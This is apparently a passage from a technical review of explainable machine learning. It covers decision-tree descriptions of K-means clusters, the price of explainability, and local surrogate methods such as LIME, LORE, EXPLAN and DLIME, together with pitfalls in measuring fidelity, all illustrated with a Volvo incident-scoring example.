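*SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) explains why this happens. CART's criterion rewards a split for separating points from different clusters but does not penalise it for breaking up a cluster. Here, CART's first split separates about 250,000 pairs of points from different clusters, whereas splitting off the two distant points would separate only 2,000.

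Dasgupta and colleagues propose the Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM) algorithm, which starts from the K-means centroids. At each node, it considers every threshold that leaves at least one centroid on each side. It counts a mistake for each point that a threshold separates from its centroid, then chooses the threshold with the fewest mistakes. It sets aside the points this threshold separates from their centroids and keeps splitting until each leaf contains one centroid. In the example, splitting off the distant points causes no mistakes and CART's split causes one, so IMM starts with the right split.

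IMM moves some cases to a different cluster, so the analyst should fit the surrogates to the cases in IMM's leaves rather than to the original clusters. The path to a leaf then describes its region with 100% precision and recall. But the path can be long. Dasgupta and colleagues construct data for which any good tree with K leaves must be K − 1 levels deep. With 27 clusters, a path in such a tree could have up to 26 conditions.

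### The price of explainability

The cost of this exactness is that the clusters become less compact. The price of explainability is the sum of squares of the best tree-shaped clustering divided by that of the best unrestricted clustering. A price of 1 means that nothing is lost. Researchers have mainly studied how high the price can get on the worst possible data, both for K-means and for K-medians, a variant that adds up absolute differences instead of squared distances:

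| | K-means | K-medians |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, upper bound | 4 | 2 |
| Two clusters, worst known data | almost 3 | almost 2 |
| K clusters, upper bound in 2020 | order of K² | order of K |
| K clusters, upper bound in 2023 | order of K ln ln K | 1 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1) |
| K clusters, worst known data | order of K | about ln K |

Dasgupta and colleagues proved the bounds for two clusters and the 2020 bounds, and Gupta and colleagues proved the 2023 bounds, which Argov and Wagner still listed as the best known in late 2025. For K-medians, the question is nearly settled. With 27 clusters, a tree can keep the total distance from points to their cluster centers to at most 4.85 times the lowest possible without a tree. Gupta and colleagues reach this bound, on average, with a simple procedure that picks thresholds at random from those that separate at least two centroids. *Early Discoveries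 of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that proved the same bound without randomness for a fixed number of clusters or features. The agent also designed versions that protect the privacy of the people in the data.

For K-means, the guarantees are too loose to be much use in practice. IMM's original bound on how many times higher the tree can make the sum of squares is 8HK + 2, where H is the depth of the tree and K is the number of clusters. With 27 clusters and the deepest possible tree, the sum of squares could be 5,618 times as high. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) cites tests on several real data sets in which this factor was close to 1, and it derives tighter bounds that depend on how clearly the clusters stand out from the noise.

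These bounds apply only when the tree splits on the same numbers that K-means used, which for Volvo are the hidden activations. A readable tree would split on waiting times and impact levels instead, so the bounds would not cover it. The analyst would have to measure how well the tree matches the clusters.

Bandyapadhyay, Fomin and colleagues (2023), in *How to find a good explanation for clustering?*, keep the clusters unchanged and remove as few cases as possible so that a tree with K leaves describes the rest exactly. In one example with five clusters, removing nine points is enough. The reader gets an exact description of the remaining cases and a list of the exceptions. Finding the shortest list is hard in general, but they give a fast algorithm whose list is at most K − 1 times that length.

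Other extensions handle clusters that K-means cannot represent. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) adapts IMM to kernel K-means, which can find curved clusters. Lopes de Souza and colleagues adapt IMM to clusterings that allow uncertainty about a case's cluster. In their version, placing a case in "cluster 1 or 2" when it belongs to cluster 1 can count as a smaller mistake than placing it in cluster 2.

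### How closely trees match real clusters

A low price does not guarantee that the tree's clusters contain the same cases as the original ones. Argov and Wagner measured this agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. They compared CART with EMN, a refinement of IMM that prefers splits with similar numbers of centroids on both sides, and with their own method, SpEx. SpEx keeps down the share of same-cluster pairs that each split separates, so it doesn't need centroids and can describe any clustering. All the trees had as many leaves as there were clusters, and the clusters in these results came from K-means:

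| Data | Numbers per case | CART | EMN | SpEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Dry beans | 16 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Handwritten digits | 512 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 512 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Newsgroup posts | 768 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The choice of method hardly matters for data with a few measured features. For the images and texts, Argov and Wagner clustered embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed by a neural network, and no tree matched the clusters well. Of these data, embeddings are the most similar to the hidden activations in the Volvo study, so a tree might match clusters of those activations poorly too. The comparison is rough because a readable tree for Volvo would split on the original features, and the Volvo network may have a much smaller hidden layer. Extra leaves could also improve the match, but they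 would make the description longer.

### MUSE: putting the region into the rule

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE, a method that chooses the regions and the rules together. Each outer rule defines a region, and the inner rules beneath it state which class the black box predicts there. For a model that diagnoses depression, an outer rule might be "smokes and does not exercise", with inner rules about age and symptoms. Users can also name the features they care about, and MUSE then builds the outer rules from those alone.

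MUSE first collects conditions, and combinations of conditions, that hold for at least 1% of the cases. It then searches for a set of rules that agrees with the black box, has few conditions, and uses different features in the outer and inner rules. The search also penalises gaps, where cases meet no rule, and overlaps, where cases meet several, both of which VINE leaves to the reader. In the experiments, the rules covered 95% to 98% of the cases, and the overlap was only 1% to 2%.

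MUSE's explanations were not especially short. For a neural network trained on the records of about 33,000 people, MUSE needed an average of ten conditions per rule to match the network's diagnosis in about 80% of cases. The other methods needed at least 20.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested a method that fixes the regions first. They picked features at random, made a region for every combination of their values, and ran an older rule learner, Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS), separately in each region. At the same fidelity, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than this method. Without fixed regions, IDS had used about as many rules as MUSE, which suggests that the advantage came from choosing the regions and rules together. The researchers did not test regions made by clustering, which might suit the black box better than arbitrary combinations.

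To find out whether people could use the explanations, Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 33 participants online and showed each of them an explanation from MUSE, IDS or Bayesian Decision Lists (BDL), whose rules the reader has to check in order. Each participant answered five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be classed as healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 participants answered the same questions with MUSE explanations whose outer rules used the features in the question:

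| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, tailored to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| BDL | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

The differences in accuracy are small. If the 33 participants were divided equally, each method received 55 answers, and MUSE's lead over IDS is about three answers. The differences in time are more impressive, especially for the tailored explanations, although a real user would have to know which features to ask for. The study also took the correct answers from the explanation rather than the network. It therefore shows that people could read the rules, but a participant could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about what the network would do.

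Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to run the same test with LIME, but in preliminary discussions people found the questions almost impossible to answer, because LIME does not show where each of its local models applies. The researchers instead asked 12 people which explanation they would rather use for such questions, and all 12 chose MUSE.

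## How does it compare with sampling around a single case?

The Volvo method uses one tree for each cluster of real incidents, whereas LIME and its successors fit a new surrogate for every case they explain, using artificial cases created around it. Several of these methods also fit trees, so their explanations are short rules like the one for incident 18.

### Queries, realism and closeness

LIME samples a new neighbourhood for every case, which by default means running the black box on 5,000 artificial cases per explanation. The Volvo network flags about 143 of every 1,000 incidents, so explaining those flags with LIME would take about 715,000 extra runs. The cluster method needs only the run that produced each incident's score. But sampling can supply as many cases as the surrogate needs, while a Volvo cluster may contain only about 56.

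Artificial cases can also be impossible. If the software draws each feature separately, it may create an incident that began 100 seconds ago but whose previous event was 300 seconds ago. The network will still score that incident, so the surrogate will partly describe how the network treats incidents that cannot occur, whereas a cluster contains only real incidents.

Text has the same problem, because deleting words at random often leaves nonsense. In *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*, Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2020) use a neural network that compresses a tweet into a short list of numbers and can decode such lists back into sentences. They sample lists close to the tweet's own, run the black box on the decoded sentences, and fit a CART tree to the results. The tree's conditions on these numbers would mean nothing to a reader, so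 the user sees example sentences from both sides of the decision instead of a rule.

Sampling can centre the neighbourhood on the case being explained. With clustering, a case at the edge of a cluster gets a tree that mostly describes cases on one side of it. But because the cases in a cluster share a tree, the trees are easier to review. Someone at Volvo could read all 27 before a manager relied on any of them, which is impossible when each tree is built only after a manager asks for an explanation.

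### LORE: a rule and its counterfactuals

In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) introduced LORE, which explains yes-or-no decisions. It creates neighbours with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly selects the best candidates, recombines them and alters them at random. One search looks for neighbours that get the same output as the case x, and it gives each candidate z the score

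fitness(z) = I[b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

where I[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A candidate at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 if it gets the same output as x and 0.9 if it doesn't, while an exact copy of x scores 1. The search therefore favours cases that are close to x but not identical to it. A separate search uses b(z) ≠ b(x) in the first term to find neighbours with the opposite output.

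Each search starts with 500 copies of x and runs for ten generations, so the searches together can take about 10,000 runs of the black box. LORE then fits a decision tree to the 1,000 neighbours using C4.5, an algorithm similar to CART. The path that x follows through the tree gives the rule. To find the counterfactual rules, which describe what would reverse the decision, LORE looks at every path to the opposite outcome and keeps those with the fewest conditions that x fails.

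Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan application the black box rejects. The rule is that clerks aged 25 or younger with an income of 900 or less get no loan. The tree has four paths to a loan:

| Path to a loan | What the applicant fails | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or younger, clerk, income above 900 | Income | Yes |
| Over 17 and up to 25, other job | Job | Yes |
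| Over 25, other job, income up to 1,500 | Age and job | No |
| Over 25, income above 1,500 | Age and income | No |

LORE counts failed conditions without considering how hard they are to change, so a small raise counts the same as a new occupation.

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on census, criminal-risk and German credit data, with three kinds of black box. They also tried simpler ways of choosing the neighbours. To test the counterfactual rules, they changed each case just enough to satisfy one and checked whether the black box reversed its decision, as the tree predicted:

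| Neighbours | Tree agrees with black box on the case | Tree agrees on the changed case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nearest real cases | 92.4% | 34.9% |
| The same plus random cases, with outcomes balanced | 96.8% | 49.1% |
| LORE's genetic algorithm | 96.2% | 58.8% |

For the case being explained, the genetic algorithm did no better than adding random cases and balancing the outcomes. It did better on counterfactuals, but about four in ten still failed. A counterfactual lies just past the tree's threshold, where a small error matters most. If the tree puts the income threshold at 900 but the black box's is 950, an applicant who follows the rule and reaches 901 is still rejected.

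The row for real cases is the closest thing to a test of clusters, and it suggests that real cases alone describe the boundary between the two decisions poorly. It isn't a very close match, though, because the German test set has only 200 people, so the "nearest" 100 are half of it.

LORE also did better than using a single tree for all the test cases. On the criminal-risk data, it agreed with the black box on 94.2% of the cases it explained, compared with 90.2% for the single tree, and its trees were about five levels deep instead of 12. It had higher agreement than LIME in six of nine combinations of dataset and black box.

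### AraucanaXAI and EXPLAN

AraucanaXAI, from Parimbelli, Buonocore and colleagues (2023), in *Why did AI get this one wrong?*, fits a CART tree to a mixture of real and artificial cases. In an example from the software's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *araucana-xai* page, it takes the 150 real cases nearest to the one in question, adds 100 artificial ones, and limits the tree to three levels. The artificial cases come from SMOTE, which picks a random point on the line between two similar real cases:

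new case = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ between 0 and 1

Sampling on the line between two incidents avoids some impossible cases. If both incidents began before their previous event, so did every incident on the line between them. But it can still produce other impossible cases, since an incident halfway between one with no repeats and one with a single repeat would have half a repeat.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) examined explanations of a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients need hospital care. AraucanaXAI's tree agreed with the model in 48 of 50 cases. In the other two, the tree explained a prediction the model hadn't made. Shapley values agreed with the model in all 50 cases because they are designed to do so.

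The ten clinicians in the study preferred the Shapley values because these were simpler. On average, they accepted 86% of the predictions, although half of the predictions they saw were wrong. They therefore accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones, despite having three kinds of explanation.

EXPLAN, by Rasouli and Yu, in *EXPLAN*, uses clustering to build the neighbourhood of a single case:

1. Draw 3,000 random cases from the distribution of the training data and run the black box on them.
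2. Fit a random forest to the outputs and use it to estimate how much each feature contributes to each prediction. Where a random case differs from x on a feature but the contributions are similar, copy the value from x. This moves the random cases closer to x.
3. Separate the cases by the black box's output and add x to each group. Split each group in two by agglomerative clustering, keep the part that contains x, and repeat as long as that part has at least 250 cases.
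4. Balance the groups with SMOTE and fit a C4.5 tree.

Because EXPLAN clusters each outcome separately, the tree sees cases from both sides of the decision. Rasouli and Yu compared it with LORE and LIME on three data sets and three black boxes. The ranges below cover all nine combinations, and the other figures are averages:

| | EXPLAN | LORE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the black box on the case | 0.99–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.84–0.94 |
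| Precision of the rule on nearby real cases | 0.90–0.97 | 0.82–0.89 | not measured |
| Length of the explanation | 3.1 conditions | 1.8 conditions | 8.4 features |
| Time per explanation | 2.0 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

The precision figures are the most informative because they come from real cases instead of the artificial ones the tree learned from. EXPLAN is more precise than LORE in all nine combinations, but its rules are longer and cover fewer cases.

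### LIMEtree and REASONX

*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) keeps LIME's sampling but replaces its linear model with a regression tree. It mainly explains image classifiers. LIME divides an image into segments, hides random combinations of them, and gives each segment a weight. In one example, a network gives a picture an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. With only the most important segment visible, the probability is still 77%. Adding the second most important segment raises it to just 81%, although LIME gives that segment a weight of 0.3. The two segments carry much of the same information, and a tree can represent this overlap, while a sum of separate weights can't.

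LIMEtree also predicts the probabilities of several classes with one tree, so a user can see which segments distinguish an Eskimo dog from a husky. LIME fits an unrelated model for each class. Sokol and Flach guarantee that, under certain conditions, the tree matches the black box perfectly. They can do so because each segment can only be on or off. The dog picture has 11 segments and so 2,048 possible versions, and a large enough tree could store the output for each one. It is difficult to keep such a tree small enough to read.

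REASONX (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) starts from a finished tree and lets users query it. The user states facts and restrictions as linear constraints, and the software finds the answers consistent with the tree. For example, one tree classifies water as liquid when the room temperature plus the heat added by a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. Given only a room temperature of −10, REASONX finds that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. LORE would need both values before it could explain anything.

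REASONX can use a global or local tree, so it could also work with cluster trees like Volvo's once the cut-off had turned their scores into classes. A manager could then rule out impossible counterfactuals by requiring that an incident be at least as old as its previous event. But REASONX's answers describe the tree, and State and colleagues stress that these answers apply to the black box only if the tree is faithful to it.

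### Missing the nearest boundary

Sampling around a case can still give a poor description of the decision near it. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) point out that LIME draws its artificial cases from the whole range of the data, then gives more weight to those near x. They applied LIME to a random forest that separates two interlocking crescents of points. For three cases in different places, the forest's nearest boundary ran in a different direction each time, but LIME drew boundaries with similar slopes because features that matter across the whole range of the data hid the ones that matter near each case.

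Their alternative searches in growing spheres around x until it finds a case with a different output. It then samples around that case and fits a linear model there. To compare the methods, they measured how well each surrogate separated the black box's two classes in a small sphere around x, using AUROC:

| Data | LIME | LIME with narrower weighting | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
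| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrower weighting barely helped, so the problem lies in where LIME samples as well as in how it weights the results.

This defect can be more extreme in a cluster, which may contain no boundary. If the black box outputs only classes and gives every case in the cluster the same one, the tree has a single leaf and no conditions, so it explains nothing despite its perfect fidelity.

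The problem is harder to notice with scores. Suppose a Volvo cluster contains five incidents with scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.40, and the first three have medium impact while the other two have high impact. A single split on impact gives an R² of 0.91, about the same as in cluster 7. All five scores are far below the cut-off of 0.9119, so the tree explains why some flagged incidents score lower than others, but not why the network flagged them or what would have cleared them.

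Clustering hidden activations makes such clusters more likely, since incidents with similar activations get similar scores. Mehdiyev and Fettke do not report the range of scores in cluster 7, so we don't know whether its tree reaches the cut-off. An analyst can check by looking for leaves with scores on both sides of the cut-off. If all the leaves are on one side, adding the nearest incidents from the other class and refitting the tree would include the boundary, much as EXPLAN does.

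### DLIME: clusters in place of random samples

Random sampling also means that LIME can give a different explanation each time it runs. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, wanted to prevent this in medical software, where they expected it to cost doctors' trust. DLIME, short for deterministic LIME, replaces the random sample with a cluster of real cases:

1. Group the training cases by agglomerative clustering, which involves no random choices. Choose the number of clusters by finding the largest gap between successive mergers.
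2. For a new patient, find the nearest training case and take its cluster.
3. Fit a linear regression to the black box's outputs for the cases in that cluster, and report the features with the largest weights.

To test repeatability, they ran LIME and DLIME ten times on one randomly chosen patient for each combination of data and black box. They compared the selected features using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of features two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. Two explanations with four features each, three of them shared, have a distance of 1 − 3/5, or 40%. The average distances were:

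| Data | LIME, random forest | LIME, neural network | DLIME, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9% | 58% | 0% |
| Liver disease | 18% | 55% | 0% |
| Hepatitis | 16% | 39% | 0% |

The LIME figures show a problem, at least for these six examples. The zeros for DLIME follow from its design, since a procedure without randomness always gives the same result on the same data. Fixing LIME's random seed would also give zeros, without making its explanations any more accurate.

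DLIME is also less local than its name suggests. It used two clusters for all three data sets, so one cluster always contained at least half of the training cases. The hepatitis data had only 64 training cases, so the smaller cluster had at most 32 for fitting a regression with about 20 features.

It is also unclear how much the explanations differ between patients. In the printed algorithm, the regression receives each case's distance from the patient where one would expect the black box's outputs. The distances are presumably weights, as in LIME. Without weights, every patient in a cluster would get the same explanation, and there would be only two explanations for the entire data set.

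Zafar and Khan link the choice of two clusters to the data having two classes. If the clusters largely matched the classes, most cases in each cluster would be on the same side of the decision boundary, and the regression would have little of that boundary to describe.

### What the 2021 tests add

A longer version, *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (Zafar and Khan, 2021), repeats the six LIME percentages exactly but describes them as averages over all the test patients. An exact match would be very unlikely if Zafar and Khan had rerun the test, so it is safest to read the figures as results for single patients.

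This version adds DLIME-Tree, which replaces the linear regression with a forest of ten trees, each up to ten levels deep. Unlike a small CART surrogate, it gives the user a list of feature contributions instead of a rule.

To measure faithfulness, Zafar and Khan compared the weights in each explanation with the coefficients of a logistic regression. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. These are the averages for the six real data sets:

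| Data | DLIME | DLIME-Tree | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Hepatitis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Liver disease | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Heart monitoring | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Across twelve data sets, six of them simulated, DLIME scored higher than LIME on seven, lower on three and the same on two. DLIME-Tree scored higher than LIME on only five. Zafar and Khan describe the two versions of DLIME as very competitive with each other, but on one simulated data set the linear version scored 0.89 and the tree version 0.37.

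Using a logistic regression as the standard also favours large clusters. Its coefficients are the same for every patient, so averaging over half the data doesn't make an explanation less accurate. In a random forest or neural network, a feature's effect can differ between patients, and the comparison doesn't show whether DLIME's clusters are small enough for those models.

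## What does a fidelity score show, and what does it hide?

A fidelity score is usually one number, either R² or the share of cases on which the surrogate and the black box agree. That number depends on which cases the analyst includes and on how much the black box's scores vary among them, so the same trees can have an R² of 0 on one set of cases and more than 0.999 on another.

### Scoring the clusters together or separately

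Suppose that a black box gives scores of 0.10 and 0.12 to the two cases in one cluster, and 0.90 and 0.92 to the two cases in another. Each cluster's tree has a single leaf and predicts the cluster's mean, 0.11 or 0.91, so every prediction is off by 0.01:

| Cases scored | Squared error of the trees | Squared error of the mean | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Second cluster | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
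| All four | 0.0004 | 0.6404 | 0.9994 |

These trees have no conditions and explain nothing. The pooled R² is high because the clustering separated the low scores from the high ones. In general,

pooled R² = s + (1 − s) · r

where s is the share of the variation in scores that lies between clusters, and r is the average R² within clusters, weighted by how much the scores vary in each. The clustering alone earns s, which is the R² of predicting each cluster's mean. If s is 0.9, trees with an r of only 0.2 still reach a pooled R² of 0.92.

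Clusters of hidden activations are likely to have a high s, since cases with similar activations get similar scores. The Volvo study's R² of 0.908 comes from inside one cluster, so it doesn't have this problem. K-LIME is more prone to it because it chooses the number of clusters by pooled R². Hall and colleagues urge users to check the local model's R² and to compare that model's output with the black box's for the case they are explaining. For one credit card customer, the two outputs were 0.817 and 0.740.

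A low R² within a cluster can also mislead, because an error of 0.01 may be too small to matter. But an error that small can change a decision near a cut-off. With Volvo's cut-off of 0.9119, the network would flag the case that scored 0.90 but not the one that scored 0.92. The tree gives both 0.91, so it would flag both.

Conversely, a high R² can accompany a large error if the scores vary widely. An R² of 0.908 means the typical error is about 30% of the scores' standard deviation. That error is 0.006 if the standard deviation is 0.02, and 0.06 if it is 0.2. Readers therefore need the error in score units as well as R².

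### Fitted, held-out or synthetic cases

An R² computed on the cases used to fit the tree measures how well the tree summarises those cases, which may be enough for a review of past incidents. A manager who wants to apply the rules to new incidents needs a score from held-out cases, which were not used to fit the tree. Software doesn't always make this the obvious choice. In a 2022 GitHub discussion, a developer quoted a function that measures how well a surrogate replicates a black box, and its input is called "training data".

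Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, report both scores. In one of their simulations, the outcome was x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise, and the black box was a gradient boosting model. They fitted SLIM, which puts a linear model in each leaf, to 1,000 cases and held out 500. These are averages over 100 repetitions at three settings for tree size:

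| Leaves | R², fitted cases | R², held-out cases | Growth in the unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 11% |
| 7.3 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 24% |
| 14.3 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 75% |

The gaps in R² are all about 0.004, but that is a much larger share of the error for the largest trees because they leave so little unexplained. These trees were still the most faithful on new cases, so the extra leaves were worth having in this simulation. Every node had to contain at least 50 cases, which probably kept the gaps small.

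Held-out cases are easy to get because fidelity doesn't depend on the true outcomes. Volvo could use incidents that are still open. An analyst would assign each one to its cluster and compare the network's score with the output of that cluster's tree. If the log has several rows for an incident, they should all be in the training set or all in the held-out set.

Synthetic cases are even easier to get. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures local fidelity on 50,000 of them, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) calculates R² on data generated around the case. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists fidelity measures that use real neighbours and others that use synthetic ones. When there are tens of thousands of synthetic cases, chance hardly affects the score. But if many of them are impossible, the score mostly describes behaviour that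 no user will encounter. Real held-out cases are therefore the better test of a rule for new incidents, though synthetic ones are useful for checking what the black box does when a feature changes, provided that the changed case could exist.

### Too few cases per leaf

A leaf predicts the mean of the cases in it, and a mean of two cases is much less reliable than a mean of fifty. Suppose that a cluster has n cases and its tree has L leaves, but the splits have nothing to do with the scores. If the scores have variance σ², the expected squared errors per case are

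fitted cases: σ²(1 − L/n)

new cases: σ²(1 + L/n)

On fitted cases, every extra leaf lowers the error, because each mean adapts to its own cases. On new cases, every extra leaf raises it. The scores of a black box aren't random, but variation that the tree's splits fail to capture has the same effect. For a cluster of 56 cases, roughly the Volvo average with one row per incident, the expected results are:

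| Depth | Leaves | Cases per leaf | R², fitted cases | R², new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 | 0.27 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.75 | 0.56 | −0.57 |

A tree of depth five would appear to explain more than half of the variation even though it explains none. A CART tree would appear to explain even more on the cases used to fit it.

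If every leaf had to hold 50 cases, as in the simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, a cluster of 56 could not be split. The analyst can use fewer clusters, shallower trees or more data. *Approximation Trees* (2018) gets more data by generating artificial cases that follow the distribution of the real ones and running the black box on them. This brings back the risk of impossible cases, so the final fidelity score should still be calculated on real ones.

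Fidelity is also hard to measure in small clusters, because holding out a fifth of 56 cases leaves only 11 for testing. Cross-validation makes better use of the 56 cases. The analyst divides the cluster into seven parts of eight cases, fits a tree to six parts, predicts the seventh, and repeats this until every part has been predicted. The analyst then computes one R² from all 56 predictions.

### When the black box nearly always gives the same answer

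When a black box outputs classes, the usual fidelity measure is the share of cases on which the tree agrees with it. If the black box flags two of the 100 incidents in a cluster, a one-leaf tree that never flags anything agrees with it on 98% of them but misses both flagged incidents.

The remedy is the one R² already applies to scores, a comparison with the best constant answer:

(agreement − share of the most common answer) / (1 − share of the most common answer)

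This measure is 0 for the tree that never flags anything and 0.5 for a tree that agrees on 99 incidents. It is undefined if the black box gives every case the same answer. *DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool for inspecting surrogates, warns that overall accuracy and R² can be inadequate when one class is rare or some errors matter more than others. *Unifying VXAI* mentions a 2021 study by Moradi and Samwald that calculates fidelity separately for each class. For the tree that never flags anything, that gives 100% for the incidents the black box left unflagged and 0% for those it flagged.

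The problem is worse within clusters than across the whole data set. The Volvo network flags about 14% of all incidents, so a tree that never flags would match it on about 86%. If clustering gathers most of the flagged incidents into a few clusters, such a tree would match the network on almost every incident in the other clusters.

State and colleagues define fidelity for a single leaf, as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer as the leaf for cases that fall in it. This is closer to what the reader of a rule wants to know, but the estimate is less reliable when the leaf has few cases. If the tree and the black box agree on all seven cases in a leaf, the estimate is 100%, but this would still happen about one time in twenty if the true rate of agreement were 65%.

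### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Perfect fidelity is possible for some black boxes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to turn any random forest into the smallest single tree that gives identical outputs. But even that tree may be far too large to read.

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe this as a trade-off among three properties. Complexity is the size of the surrogate, such as a tree's depth and number of leaves or a linear model's number of features. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate matches the black box, which they also measure separately for positive and negative cases. Coverage is the size of the region the surrogate is meant to describe. They represent it by the radius of a sphere around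 one case, whereas for a cluster tree it is the cluster's share of the cases.

For a given coverage, the best surrogates form a Pareto frontier, a curve along which higher fidelity requires more complexity. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that a smaller region improves the whole curve. In their illustration, a tree with seven leaves matches the black box on 92% of all points. They expect a tree of the same size to do at least as well within a suitable smaller region, or a smaller tree to reach the same 92% there. An analyst can fix coverage, fidelity or complexity and study how the other two vary.

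Poyiadzi and colleagues varied the size of the region being explained, mainly on toy data with two features. For a neural network that separates two crescents of points, they fitted logistic regressions to spheres of different sizes, with 2,000 sampled points in each. Fidelity generally rose as the sphere shrank. One feature's coefficient also changed from positive to negative, which reversed that feature's effect in the explanation of the same case. For a second network, decision trees with no size limit became simpler as the region shrank. On a diabetes data set, linear models for smaller regions generally had higher fidelity and needed fewer features. They therefore recommend looking at a range of radii instead of choosing one in advance.

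The rule has exceptions, because a small region can be harder to match than average. Suppose a black box gives the same output everywhere except in one corner, where its outputs alternate like the squares of a chessboard. A tree with a single leaf may match it on 98% of all cases but on only half the cases in the corner. Cases near a decision boundary, which people are most likely to ask about, may well be in such a corner.

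In their experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues could draw 2,000 points from a sphere of any size. But with a fixed set of 1,500 real incidents, adding clusters leaves fewer incidents for each tree. At some point, the harm from having fewer cases per leaf outweighs the benefit of describing a simpler region. Finding that point requires testing the trees on held-out cases.

Rule sets involve the same trade-off when they leave some cases unexplained. Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta (2024), in *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees*, present SRules, which keeps only precise rules and has no default rule for the cases they don't cover. Across six data sets, it covered 60% of cases with about 11 rules on average. A version that adds rules for the uncovered cases covered 73% with about 17 rules. The results describe only the covered cases. For a random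 forest on a data set of heart scans, one or two rules had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 89% against the true outcomes but covered only 35% of cases.

### How closely surrogates match random forests

In the broadest recent test of surrogates, Mairhöfer and colleagues (2026) trained forests of 500 trees and compared 12 ways of describing them, plus an ordinary CART tree fitted to the true outcomes. They used 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and 67 public data sets with between 55 and 577,601 cases. Of the public data sets, 28 had numerical outcomes and 39 had classes. They measured fidelity on held-out cases, using tenfold cross-validation for the public data. For most tree methods, each leaf had to hold at least 10% of the training cases, so a tree could have at most ten leaves.

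For numerical outcomes, SLIM came closest to the forest on 23 of the 28 public data sets. A single linear model was among the three best methods on 14 and beat SLIM on three, so some forests behave simply enough to be explained without regions. SLIM was not available for classification, where inTrees, which arranges rules from the forest's own trees in an ordered list, had the best average rank. CTree, which uses a statistical test to choose the feature for each split, ranked second, and CART fitted to the forest's outputs ranked third. CART did best on the 13 largest data sets.

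The methods also differed greatly in size. In the simulations, Mairhöfer and colleagues counted all the splits in a tree or all the conditions in a rule set:

| Method | What it produces | Size, numerical outcomes | Size, classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | A new tree built to resemble those in the forest | 3–4 | 2–5 |
| CART and CTree | A tree fitted to the forest's outputs | Usually under 10 | 5–9 |
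| inTrees | An ordered list of rules | Usually under 10 | 5–9 |
| SLIM | A tree with a linear model in each leaf | Usually under 10 | Not tested |
| SIRUS | A weighted set of short rules | 14–15 | Not tested |
| MRT | One of the forest's own trees | Up to 671 | 25–76 |

SLIM has an advantage partly because the count includes the splits but not the coefficients in the leaves. A SLIM tree therefore has more to read than a CART tree with the same number of splits.

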